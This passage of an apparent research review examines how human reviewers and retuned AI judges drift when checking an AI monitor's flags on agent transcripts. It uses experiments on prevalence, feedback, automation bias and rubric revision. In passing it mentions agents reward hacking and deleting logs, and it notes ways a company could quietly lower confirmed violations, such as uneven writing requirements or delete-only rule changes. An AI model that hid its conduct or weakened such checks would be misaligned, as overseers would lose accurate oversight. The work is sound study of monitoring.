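As violations became rarer, a reviewer who behaved like Levari's students would confirm more borderline flags, and one who behaved like the baggage screeners would overturn more. The experiments differed mainly in feedback. Levari's students never learned whether an answer was right, while participants in many search experiments find out after every image.

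Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested this directly with people recruited online. Each participant judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer on whether it was right, and another 600 without feedback. In both halves, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 dots. After the drop, people called more dots blue without feedback, as Levari's students had, but fewer with it.

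Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice themselves saying "no" more often, suspect they have become too reluctant, and compensate by saying "yes" more. People with feedback, they suggest, see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because most of the dots are purple, so they say "yes" less often. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar split when people searched for a letter T among Ls. People with feedback missed more of the rare targets, while those without it raised more false alarms but showed no reliable change in misses.

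Knowing that targets are rare can also make people reluctant to report them, even without feedback. This may explain why the radiologists missed cancers, since they got no feedback at the time on their misses but knew that cancer is rare in screening. Reviewing this research in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) add that people widen a category most when they have no clear standard to apply. For example, most people agree on what a T is, but not on where blue begins. A precise rubric might therefore keep reviewers from becoming stricter but not from becoming more lenient.

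Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* describes a later experiment by Levari in which cases in the rare category became more extreme as they became rarer. Participants then widened the category less, or not at all. A plausible reason is that people judge a borderline case against others they have seen recently. If so, a few flagrant violations in the queue could stop reviewers from treating minor ones as serious.

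### What happens as the queue gets cleaner

How rare violations seem to a reviewer depends on how often they appear in the queue, not on the base rate among all cases. In the ten-round example, retuning removes so many false flags that violations make up a growing share of what reviewers see.

Levari and colleagues ran one experiment in which the share of blue dots rose, from 6% to 50%. The 22 students, who got no feedback, narrowed their idea of blue. Reviewers who did the same would overturn more borderline flags with every round, so the monitor would lose recall faster than it does with a constant 5% error rate. The search experiments suggest that reviewers who got complete and accurate feedback would instead become more willing to confirm flags as the queue improved.

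The opposite case is a queue that fills up with false flags, perhaps because the agents have begun to behave better or a new version of the monitor flags too much. Without feedback, reviewers might start to confirm harmless cases. If they get feedback, or simply know that most flags are false, they might instead overturn real ones.

Few companies could give their reviewers complete feedback, since that would require already knowing the right answers. Some reviewers may get one-sided feedback instead. A team has a reason to appeal when a reviewer confirms a flag that holds up its work, but nobody is likely to appeal when a reviewer overturns one, so the reviewer would hear mainly about false positives. Caruso and colleagues describe two experiments with distorted feedback, one of them on mammograms, in which exaggerating people's misses made them report more targets. Feedback mostly about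 false positives would presumably make reviewers more lenient, even if nobody asked them to be.

### Replications and exceptions

The widening effect has also appeared in several other tasks, though usually in a weaker form. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* reproduced it with dots and then with shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded. But Levari was a co-author, and the effect disappeared with the shapes when people had just completed the half with feedback, as they seemed to carry over the reluctance they had learned there. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* reports a small widening for symptoms of mental illness. Albrecht and Spektor note that the effect seems to occur when people judge women's body size but not men's, which is hard to explain if it is a basic feature of how people sort things. FORRT's page *Prevalence-induced concept change*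 nominates the 2018 paper for replication and calls for new data, ideally from laboratories.

Results are less consistent for tasks with a clearer right answer. In three studies, people judged whether two photographs showed the same person and received no feedback. One study found that people reported rare targets more readily, one found a small shift in that direction, and one found no significant change. Fingerprint examiners showed no shift without feedback, but became more reluctant to report rare targets when they received it.

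The tendency to miss rare targets is more consistent, but it also has exceptions. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found that even novices did not miss more targets when targets were rare, possibly because the task was easy. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, while novices were more willing when fractures were rare. The statistical evidence for that reversal was fairly weak.

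### Tiredness, boredom, quotas and learning

A reviewer who makes more mistakes late in a shift may be tired, bored, or hurrying to meet a quota, or may have learned to expect a certain kind of case. A company needs to know which, because a rest break won't correct a mistaken expectation.

Vigilance experiments ask people to watch for an occasional signal over a long period. In one from the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Colquhoun and Baddeley showed in the 1960s that the decline was steeper when people had practised with more signals than the task contained. Part of the decline therefore came from learning how rare the signals were, rather than from tiredness.

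Levari's students who saw a constant mix of dots provide a rough test of whether time alone changes people's judgments. Their answers to the last 200 dots almost exactly matched their answers to the first 200, although they could rest after every 50. Evans's radiologists read 100 mammograms in about three hours in the laboratory and missed only 12% of the cancers. Neither group got worse nearly as fast as the tiring reviewer in Turan's simulation. But a three-hour session can't show how months of full-time reviewing would affect people's judgments.

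Boredom is harder to pin down. With feedback, Lyu's online participants sometimes failed to report even the bluest dots once blue became rare, and they answered slightly faster. This could mean that they had stopped looking carefully, or that "no" had become a habit. Hurry doesn't seem to explain most misses in search tasks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a set of experiments in which neither slowing people down nor having them work in pairs helped them find rare targets. Short bursts of common targets, with feedback, did help, but they also led to more false alarms. (Caruso and colleagues cite another study in which a forced delay did reduce the shift in people's standards.)

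None of these experiments tested a workplace quota. The nearest evidence comes from Caruso and colleagues, who found no reliable link between time limits on each search and how far people's standards shifted. But tasks with short limits also tend to be simpler, so this is little evidence of how a reviewer would judge with 40 transcripts to finish by five o'clock. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but rarity still had a stronger effect than reward.

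The best data on ordinary labelling work come from *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks* (Peters, Hashemi and Rae, 2023). The data cover 42,611 ratings by 751 people who judged whether search results for music, videos and apps matched the query. Experts checked every rating and found about 10% wrong. A model trained to predict the errors did moderately well, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.75. It relied heavily on each person's past error rate and experience, and on features of the task.

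The model's inputs also included the time since the start of the session and the number of tasks already completed. Peters and colleagues don't isolate the effect of either, so the study can't show how much tiredness contributed. Even a clear link between session length and errors would be hard to interpret, because people who do badly may stop early.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to separate some of these causes. They split the error when person *i* labels case *j* on occasion *t* into three parts:

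$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

β is the difficulty of the case, ρ is the person's lasting tendencies, and σ covers passing conditions such as tiredness or distraction. Modeling drift would require another term that changes with the date. To estimate these terms, a company would need to give the same reviewers the same cases more than once, for example at the start and end of a shift and again after a day off. Errors from tiredness should become less common after rest, but a changed standard should persist the next morning. If the mix of cases in the queue caused the change, several reviewers' standards should shift in the same direction.

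### From half a second to ten minutes

None of these experiments used agent transcripts. Students in Levari's experiments saw each dot or face for half a second. The research proposals averaged about 25 words, far shorter than an agent's transcript. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a case can reread the rubric, look up earlier decisions and ask a colleague. These habits might keep a standard steady, but Levari and colleagues didn't test them.

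There is also no correct answer to whether a purplish dot is blue, so a student who changes the boundary between blue and purple hasn't necessarily made a mistake. But a company's rule is supposed to mean the same thing in December as in June, so the same change in a reviewer would be drift.

The blood-cell study by Lyu and colleagues is the best guide to how much training helps. It asked 25 novices and 21 professionals with laboratory experience, mostly medical technologists, to identify blast cells, which can be a sign of leukaemia. The share of blast cells among the cells shown fell from 50% to 20%. Both groups became more reluctant to report blast cells when they received feedback, though the professionals shifted less. Neither group changed significantly without feedback. Professionals who examined more than 1,000 blood smears a year shifted with feedback, as did those who examined fewer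 than 500, but each of these subgroups had only nine people.

Trained reviewers' judgments are therefore likely to shift less than students' did, and in some tasks they may not shift at all without feedback. The experiments are a better guide to the direction of a shift than to its size, and predicting even the direction requires knowing what feedback reviewers get and how common they expect violations to be. Unlike the students, reviewers of flagged cases know that a monitor has already picked out every case they open, which also informs their expectations.

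## Experiments on people who see the machine's verdict first

Reviewers usually see the monitor's score, and often its reasons, before they read a flagged transcript. This can pull their verdicts towards the monitor's, apart from any effect of tiredness or the rarity of violations. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for the general tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

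*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss something because the machine didn't flag it. A reviewer who confirms a flag on an innocent program makes an error of commission. If the monitor's summary mentions reward hacking but not that the agent also deleted its logs, a reviewer who confirms the reward hacking and checks nothing else makes an error of omission.

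The effect can be very strong, even among experts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

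### Why a confirmed flag is not a second opinion

Companies treat a reviewer's verdict as a check on the monitor, which works best if the two are independent. Let *V* be the truth about a case, *M* the monitor's verdict and *R* the reviewer's. The reviewer's label is independent if

$$P(R \mid V, M) = P(R \mid V)$$

A reviewer's agreement should count in the monitor's favor only if the reviewer would have been just as likely to reach the same verdict without seeing the monitor's. Anchoring breaks this condition, and agreement that the monitor caused is then wrongly counted in its favor.

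Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much better a model appears to perform when it is judged against labels from people who have seen its suggestions. They asked 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, with five people reading each excerpt. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model. In the main test, the overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's was 40% when people worked alone and between 81% and 87% when they saw the suggestions.

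Schroeder and colleagues then compared GPT-4's labels with each set of human labels using F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those who had seen GPT-4's suggestions in text form.

Adding more reviewers doesn't remove the influence of a machine's suggestion if they all see it. Five people unanimously chose only 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, but 38% when the software had already highlighted them. A company might take that higher agreement as a sign that the labels are reliable.

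The people who saw suggestions felt more confident and didn't seem to be rushing. They spent longer on each excerpt, partly because they had an extra question to answer, and failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others. But the themes were open to interpretation, so some of the labels they adopted may have been improvements. Experts applying a precise rubric might shift less toward the suggestions.

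### How a small bias grows

If reviewers' corrections train the monitor and the monitor's verdicts influence reviewers, a bias could grow as it passes between them. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this one step at a time in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

Glickman and Sharot began by showing 50 people 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asking whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition model on those 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. The model chose "more sad" for 65.3% of them.

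Another 50 people then did the task alone, followed by 300 rounds with the model. In each round they gave their own answer, saw the model's and could change theirs. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the model disagreed with them.

More importantly, participants learned the model's bias and applied it to new faces. Their first answers changed too, even though they came before participants saw the model's answer for that set. Working alone, participants had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the model, that share rose from 50.7% in the first block of rounds to 61.4% in the last.

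For comparison, Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the model. A second group of 50 studied the first group's answers and then judged new faces, and another 50 people saw the second group's judgments.

| Share of sets judged "more sad" | With a model | With people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Model or people who learned from the first group | 65.3% | 54.8% |
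| Final group, working alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| Final group, first answers while seeing others' judgments | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The small rise in the last row of the people-only column could easily be due to chance. People were also less willing to change their answers for another person, and did so in only 11% of disagreements.

The difference arose partly because the model was more biased and partly because people knew it was an AI. When Glickman and Sharot told 50 people that the model's answers came from a person, the share of "more sad" answers still rose, but only to 55.3% in the last block. The share reached 54.6% among another 50 people who saw human answers and believed they came from an AI.

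The model exaggerated the original bias because the answers it learned from were so inconsistent, with only 63% of them correct. When Glickman and Sharot trained the model on correct labels with a 3-point lean towards "more sad", it reproduced the 3-point lean, but when they used random labels with the same lean, it chose "more sad" every time. With no pattern to learn, a model makes the fewest mistakes by always giving the more common answer, as with Taori and Hashimoto's nurses and doctors. Retraining could therefore turn reviewers' slight leniency into a large one, especially on cases where their verdicts are inconsistent.

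A good monitor could also improve its reviewers. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points when they worked with an accurate algorithm. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points. The two effects were equally strong by Glickman and Sharot's measures, but people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Asking reviewers whether the monitor has swayed them is therefore a poor test.

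Some projects, such as *WhoSaidIt (2026)*, which labels text in several languages, hide the model's output until people have recorded their own judgments. This protects each person's first verdict on a case from direct anchoring. But Glickman and Sharot's participants also answered first, and their answers still drifted as they saw more of the model's answers.

The face experiment included only one pass through the loop, with no second model trained on the final group's answers. It also didn't test how long the learned bias lasts.

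### Suggestions that learn from each person

Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, retrained a model while people were using it. They asked 21 students to sort tweets about pandemic measures into four categories: unrelated, neutral comment, support and opposition. Seven worked without suggestions, and seven saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. The other seven began with the same suggestions, but in the second round the model also learned from each student's own labels, updating after every ten tweets.

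The students accepted about the same share of suggestions in both rounds, whereas the share should have risen if they were becoming more trusting. It went from 73% to 72% with the unchanging model and from 68% to 69% with the personalised models.

Individual results varied widely around these averages. After 40 labels from its student, every personalised model disagreed with the original on at least ten tweets. One student accepted fewer suggestions as the model adapted. Another, whose model had changed relatively little, accepted the most.

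A steady acceptance rate is also hard to interpret. Acceptance should rise if the model learns a student's habits, even if the student never defers to it, and it should also rise if the student starts to copy the model. The rate could stay the same if a student came to trust the model more while its suggestions got worse. Telling these possibilities apart would require tweets that have settled labels and that neither the model nor the student has seen before.

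The study included 60 control tweets with expert labels. Students labelled 71% of them correctly without suggestions, 91% with the fixed model and 83% with the personalised ones. But the control tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers had used to build the original model, and its suggestions matched the experts' labels on 97% of them, so students could do very well by accepting almost every suggestion. On other expert-labelled tweets held back from training, the model was right only 68% of the time.

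One student in the personalised group did accept almost every suggested label, spending less than a second on each tweet. Beck, Lee and colleagues removed that student's labels from the dataset. A company that doesn't check for this would retrain its monitor on labels that mark nearly all of the monitor's own verdicts as correct.

### Harsh marks from a machine

People may also correct a machine's mistakes more readily in one direction than the other. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that had received 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Before giving their own marks, some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest read that an AI system had.

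When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark, while those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.58 points away, about 14% further. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague average.

When the 5 was too generous, the average errors were 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI label therefore made teachers more likely to leave an unfairly low mark standing, but had no clear effect on how they treated an unfairly high one.

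Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The study's evidence for this is weak because teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own marks, and on average they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the mark was harsh. The effect appeared stronger among younger teachers and those confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

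A monitor's closest equivalent to an unfairly low mark is a flag on an innocent case. If reviewers behave like these teachers, they will confirm more false flags from an AI than from a colleague. But each teacher marked only one exercise in the main test, so the study can't show whether they would become more sceptical after seeing the AI make the same mistake 20 times.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

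The strongest evidence that experts can trust AI too little comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists moved towards the AI's answers, but by less than its accuracy justified. The estimates improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and worsened them when it was uncertain.

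The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were looking at. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a monitor's flag. Suppose half the transcripts in a queue contain violations, and a certain suspicious line is four times as common in those as in innocent ones. After reading the line, the reviewer should put the odds of a violation at 4 to 1, or 80%. If the monitor flagged the transcript only because of that line, the flag adds no evidence. A reviewer who counts it as a second piece of evidence of the same strength would multiply the odds by four again and get 16 to 1, or 94%.

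These results are compatible with the mammogram experiment. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happened when suggestions were wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists' use of a real AI with the best possible use of it. Someone can give a good system too little weight overall and still accept some of its mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, it is usually best to leave a case either to the AI or to a radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's estimate.

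### When people defer and when they overcorrect

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The AI's figure was wrong in four of the seven cases used for scoring. They call accepting a wrong suggestion undercorrection and rejecting a right one overcorrection.

People caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a technical distinction. Difficult rules can therefore lead to both undercorrection and overcorrection. A transcript of several million tokens is also very hard to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when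 an AI's output is harder to check.

Participants who were sceptical of AI overcorrected more, while those who liked it undercorrected more. The sceptics were more accurate overall, which is less surprising given that most of the scored suggestions were wrong. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no clear difference, and neither did a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants.

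Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They made fewer corrections, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in the full statistical analysis. A company might get a similar effect by asking reviewers to write a paragraph when they confirm a flag but not when they overturn one. Confirmed flags would probably fall even if the threshold and the rubric stayed the same, so someone who wanted fewer confirmed violations could use this requirement to get them without attracting much notice.

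General training in AI doesn't reliably prevent deference. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in which doctors could consult ChatGPT about fictional patients. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician, but those who received advice with planted errors still reasoned significantly worse than those who received sound advice. Warnings about particular cases may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial of 72 doctors, in which those who saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal beside each recommendation scored higher. Three other language models supplied the ratings, so this method depends on those models not making the same mistakes as the first.

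### Effects on the next version

The first round of the earlier example shows how each type of error would affect retuning. The monitor raises 575 flags, of which 80 are real and 495 are false. The error rates below are made up.

| Reviewers' behaviour | Flags confirmed | False flags confirmed | Real flags overturned | Precision according to the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 80 | 0 | 0 | 14% |
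| Confirm a fifth of false flags | 179 | 99 | 0 | 31% |
| Overturn a fifth of real flags | 64 | 0 | 16 | 11% |
| Do both | 163 | 99 | 16 | 28% |

The monitor's true precision is 14% in every row. When reviewers confirm a fifth of the false flags, more than half of the "violations" in the log are innocent cases. The monitor then looks more than twice as precise as it is, and retraining it on those labels would make it stricter. If reviewers also became biased in the same way as the monitor, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did with their AI, they would confirm a larger share of false flags in the next round.

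Overturning 16 of the 80 real flags trains the next version to ignore similar violations. The mistake may not show up in the total number of confirmed flags, because if reviewers also confirmed 16 false flags, they would still confirm 80, the same number as if they had made no mistakes.

The best reviewer for a queue also depends on how many of its flags are real. Suppose a sceptical reviewer confirms 10% of false flags and overturns 20% of real ones, while a trusting reviewer confirms 40% of false flags and overturns 5% of real ones. In the first queue, the sceptic makes about 66 mistakes and the trusting reviewer about 202. After ten rounds of retuning, the queue in the earlier example contains 48 real flags and 14 false ones, so the sceptic would make about 11 mistakes and the trusting reviewer about 8. A company that chose sceptics because they did well at the start could end up with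 the less accurate reviewers. In both queues, sceptics would also overturn four times as many real violations as trusting reviewers.

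## Experiments on rewriting and retraining AI judges

Retuning can introduce new errors even when the reviewers' verdicts are right. Researchers have studied this mostly with AI judges, models that grade another model's work against written criteria. An AI auditor does a similar job but raises a flag instead of giving a failing grade. Some experiments used people's judgments to change the judge, while others used labels from another AI model or from test cases written to have a known answer.

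### Criteria that change during grading

The term "criteria drift" comes from Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?* They built EvalGen, a tool for developers who want automatic checks on a language model's output. GPT-4 first suggests criteria, such as a word limit, which the developer can edit. It then writes several versions of each check, either as computer code or as instructions for an AI judge. Meanwhile the developer marks sample outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that agrees best with those marks. The measure of agreement is

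$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2\,C\,(1-F)}{C + (1-F)}$$

where *C* is the share of bad outputs that the checks catch and *F* is the share of good outputs that they wrongly fail. In one test, on information extracted from doctors' calls with patients, the checks caught 33% of the bad outputs and failed 10% of the good ones, for an alignment of 48%. The formula treats the two rates alike, which wouldn't suit a company that considers a missed violation far worse than a false alarm.

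Nine people who build products with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The sample task was to pick out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require this only of most names. A reviewer of AI agents would do something similar if they decided that a forbidden shortcut is acceptable because so many agents take it.

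One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Those labels would have trained a judge on a standard the participant no longer held. Most participants also saw GPT-4's suggested criteria before they started grading, which may have anchored them.

Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading. They doubt that more time would resolve this, because the criteria depended on which outputs people saw. The sessions showed live human judgments changing within an hour, but were too short to show whether the changes would continue for months.

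### Learning from the outputs, or adapting to them

Some of this change is learning. Teachers often revise a marking scheme after reading a few essays, and a developer who finds an unforeseen kind of error has a good reason to add a rule against it. If the developer makes the change deliberately and applies it to earlier cases too, it is closer to recalibration than to drift.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers), ten lay users and five language models to write criteria before and after seeing a model's answers. After an answer recommended the paleo diet, one dietitian added a rule against recommending it, apparently drawing on professional knowledge that the answer had brought to mind. But people and models also began to write criteria describing features already in the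 answers, such as bulleted lists. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is criteria drift or overfitting, meaning that the criteria fit those particular answers too closely.

Everyone working on a given question saw the same three answers, so the study can't settle this. A company could find out more by giving two groups of reviewers different transcripts and then having both groups judge the same new cases. If the groups' standards differed by more than chance would explain, the transcripts probably shaped those standards.

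People can also change their minds about something that hasn't changed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. The participants didn't know in advance that one idea would appear in both rounds. Its average score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. Individual scores varied so much that a change of less than about 4.4 points could easily be noise. The weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity didn't change detectably.

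Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The newly chosen ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the unchanged idea's score rose by more than that, so subtracting its rise left no gain. The title refers to drift, but the ratings fit inconsistency at least as well, and the corrected result is too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement. The experiment does show why a company that retests reviewers on old cases needs many such cases, since one changed verdict is very weak evidence about whether the reviewers' standard has changed.

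### What happens when a model revises the rubric

A standard can also change a lot without any human corrections. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) wrote 108 security reports about 12 invented cloud-computing systems. Of these, 36 were correct and 72 had a flaw, such as a missing or invented security problem. An AI judge compared each report with a list of facts about the system and answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A report passed only if every answer was yes. Failing a correct report is equivalent to a false positive, and passing a flawed one to a false negative.

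The researchers then asked AI models to revise the checklists four times in a row, looking for gaps and ambiguities, without showing the models any labels. With the original human-written checklists, the judge had passed 97.2% of correct reports. That fell to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another after free revision by Claude Opus, to 5.6% after revision by Claude Haiku, and to 63.9% after revision by Claude Sonnet.

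In the worse of the two Opus runs, the judge caught 71 of the 72 flawed reports, up from 60, but it also failed 33 more correct reports. All 11 extra catches were reports that left out a weakness the checklists' author hadn't planned for. In the one system that Asgari and colleagues describe in full, the revised checklist had become so demanding that almost no report could pass. The judge failed such a report without noticing the missing weakness, for the same three reasons it failed every correct report: the report recommended no fix, didn't mention a logging gap on a second storage account, and left out some minor weaknesses.

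The revising models kept adding things they considered part of a good report, especially advice on how to fix the problems, which the task had never asked for. Opus increased the number of checks requiring such advice from 1 to 13 across the 12 systems. Each new check gives a correct report another chance to fail. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, independently of one another, only

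$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

will pass all ten. Replacing the judge didn't help, because Haiku, Sonnet and Opus all passed just 5.6% of correct reports with the same revised checklists. These are all Claude models, so another company's model might have behaved differently.

### Tests that share the reviser's mistake

Testing each new checklist can fail to catch this problem. Asgari and colleagues tested a different set of checklists, which a model had written and which passed only 5.6% of correct reports from the start. The model wrote 72 test reports, decided which ones should pass, and revised the checklists wherever the judge disagreed. In every round the judge agreed with the model on at least 71 of the 72 test reports, but after three rounds the checklists still passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports.

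The tests failed because the model had put remediation advice into the reports it meant to pass. The reports met the same mistaken standard as the checklists, so agreement between them could not show whether the standard was right.

A single revision using 36 labelled reports worked much better, raising the share of correct reports passed to between 80.6% and 83.3% without reducing the number of faulty reports caught. The labels said only "pass" or "fail", but some of the passing reports contained no advice, so the model could infer that advice was optional. The labelled reports covered four of the 12 systems. On the other eight, the judge passed 75% of correct reports, which is a fairer measure of how well the revision works on systems it wasn't based on.

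No human corrected the judge in this experiment. According to the model's prompt, security analysts had supplied the labels, but the labels actually followed from how the researchers had written the reports.

### Stricter in most tests, but not in every way

Asgari and colleagues also had models revise the improved checklists, again without labels. The table compares the two starting points, with one Opus run for each and Sonnet as the judge. The flawed reports include the 12 "unplanned omissions," which left out a weakness the author hadn't planned for.

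| Checklists | Correct reports passed | Flawed reports caught | Unplanned omissions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 97.2% | 83.3% | 0% |
| The same, after four revisions | 5.6% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Improved with labels | 83.3% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, after four revisions | 80.6% | 84.7% | 8.3% |

The model had learned from the labels to include an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. Opus removed that question from nearly every checklist, calling it "vague" in one of its notes. The judge then caught only one of the 12 unplanned omissions, although it still caught all the other flaws.

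Still, the largest changes were towards strictness, and this also happened with human labels. Asgari and colleagues used two public datasets in which human annotators had marked whether summaries and answers were faithful to their sources. They used some of the labels to improve a checklist for each dataset, then had Opus revise each checklist twice without the labels. The pass rate fell from 78.4% to 58.8% for faithful summaries and from 71.4% to 48.2% for faithful answers. However, the annotators had labelled the texts for the original datasets, not to correct this judge.

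This is the opposite of the ten-round example, where the monitor flagged less and less. It would be much easier to notice. A monitor that passed only 5.6% of innocent cases would wrongly flag about 9,350 of the 9,900 innocent transcripts in that example. But a company could miss the problem if it tested the monitor mainly on violations. If 90% of the test cases are flawed, a checklist that passes 5.6% of correct reports and catches 98.6% of flawed ones is right 89% of the time. The loss of the question about other weaknesses would be harder to notice, because the reports it used to catch would stop reaching reviewers.

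### Why deleting checks was safer

When the model could only delete or merge checks, results on the security reports stayed stable. The share of correct reports that passed rose from 97.2% to 100% with the human-written checklists and didn't change with the improved ones. The judge caught as many flaws as before. This makes sense because every check is a possible reason to fail a report, so removing one can't make a correct report fail. Merging is less safe because it can produce a longer and more demanding question. On the summaries, delete-only revision lowered the share of faithful summaries that passed from 78.4% to 70.6%, though this could be due to chance.

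But deleting checks can make a judge more lenient. The instructions required at least four checks per system, and the human-written checklists had all reached that minimum by the end, so the experiment doesn't show how many checks the model would have deleted without it. A delete-only rule would also suit anyone who wanted fewer flags, because every allowed change would remove a reason to flag something.

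Asgari and colleagues therefore tested ways to decide which changes to accept. They gave each check a share of the credit for every flawed report it helped to catch, and a share of the blame for every correct report it helped to fail. If *k* checks fail a report, each gets a share of

$$\frac{1}{k}$$

This is the check's Shapley value, a standard way to divide the result of joint work. If we add the checks to an empty checklist in random order, the first of the *k* changes the verdict, and each of them is equally likely to come first. A check that is the only one to fail a flawed report gets full credit, and deleting it would let that report pass.

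Across free and restricted revision, the models removed 186 checks from the security checklists. Of these, 78 had been the only check to catch some flawed report and just two had helped to fail a correct one, so the models deleted far more useful checks than harmful ones.

The most reliable safeguard blocked revisions that removed the only check that caught a labelled flaw, added a check that failed a labelled correct report, or changed a check that came from a person or from labels. With this safeguard, nine of ten series of revisions stayed within five points of their starting quality on the eight systems set aside for testing. A simpler before-and-after test on the other four systems accepted one revision that changed no verdicts there but cut the share of correct reports passed from 95.8% to 70.8% on the eight test systems. A reference set can miss a change in the same way if it contains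 no cases that the change affects.

### When the mix of cases changes

A judge retuned on good human labels can still do badly when new kinds of cases arrive. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) had AI judges score chatbot conversations for bias, toxicity and unsuitable personalisation. Each test used a sequence of 500 conversation turns. At six points, software rewrote the judge's prompt using human scores for the turns so far. After the 214th turn, the mix of high and low scores changed abruptly.

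All 12 setups then lost some of their advantage over a judge whose prompt had never changed, and some runs did worse than it. In one group of tests, a method that rewrote only the scoring rubric had reduced the typical error by 58% before the change. Right after the change, its error was 12% higher than the unchanged judge's. By the end it was 25% lower, so later retuning recovered part of the advantage. Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the prompts had become too specialised for the earlier cases, although they didn't test this directly.

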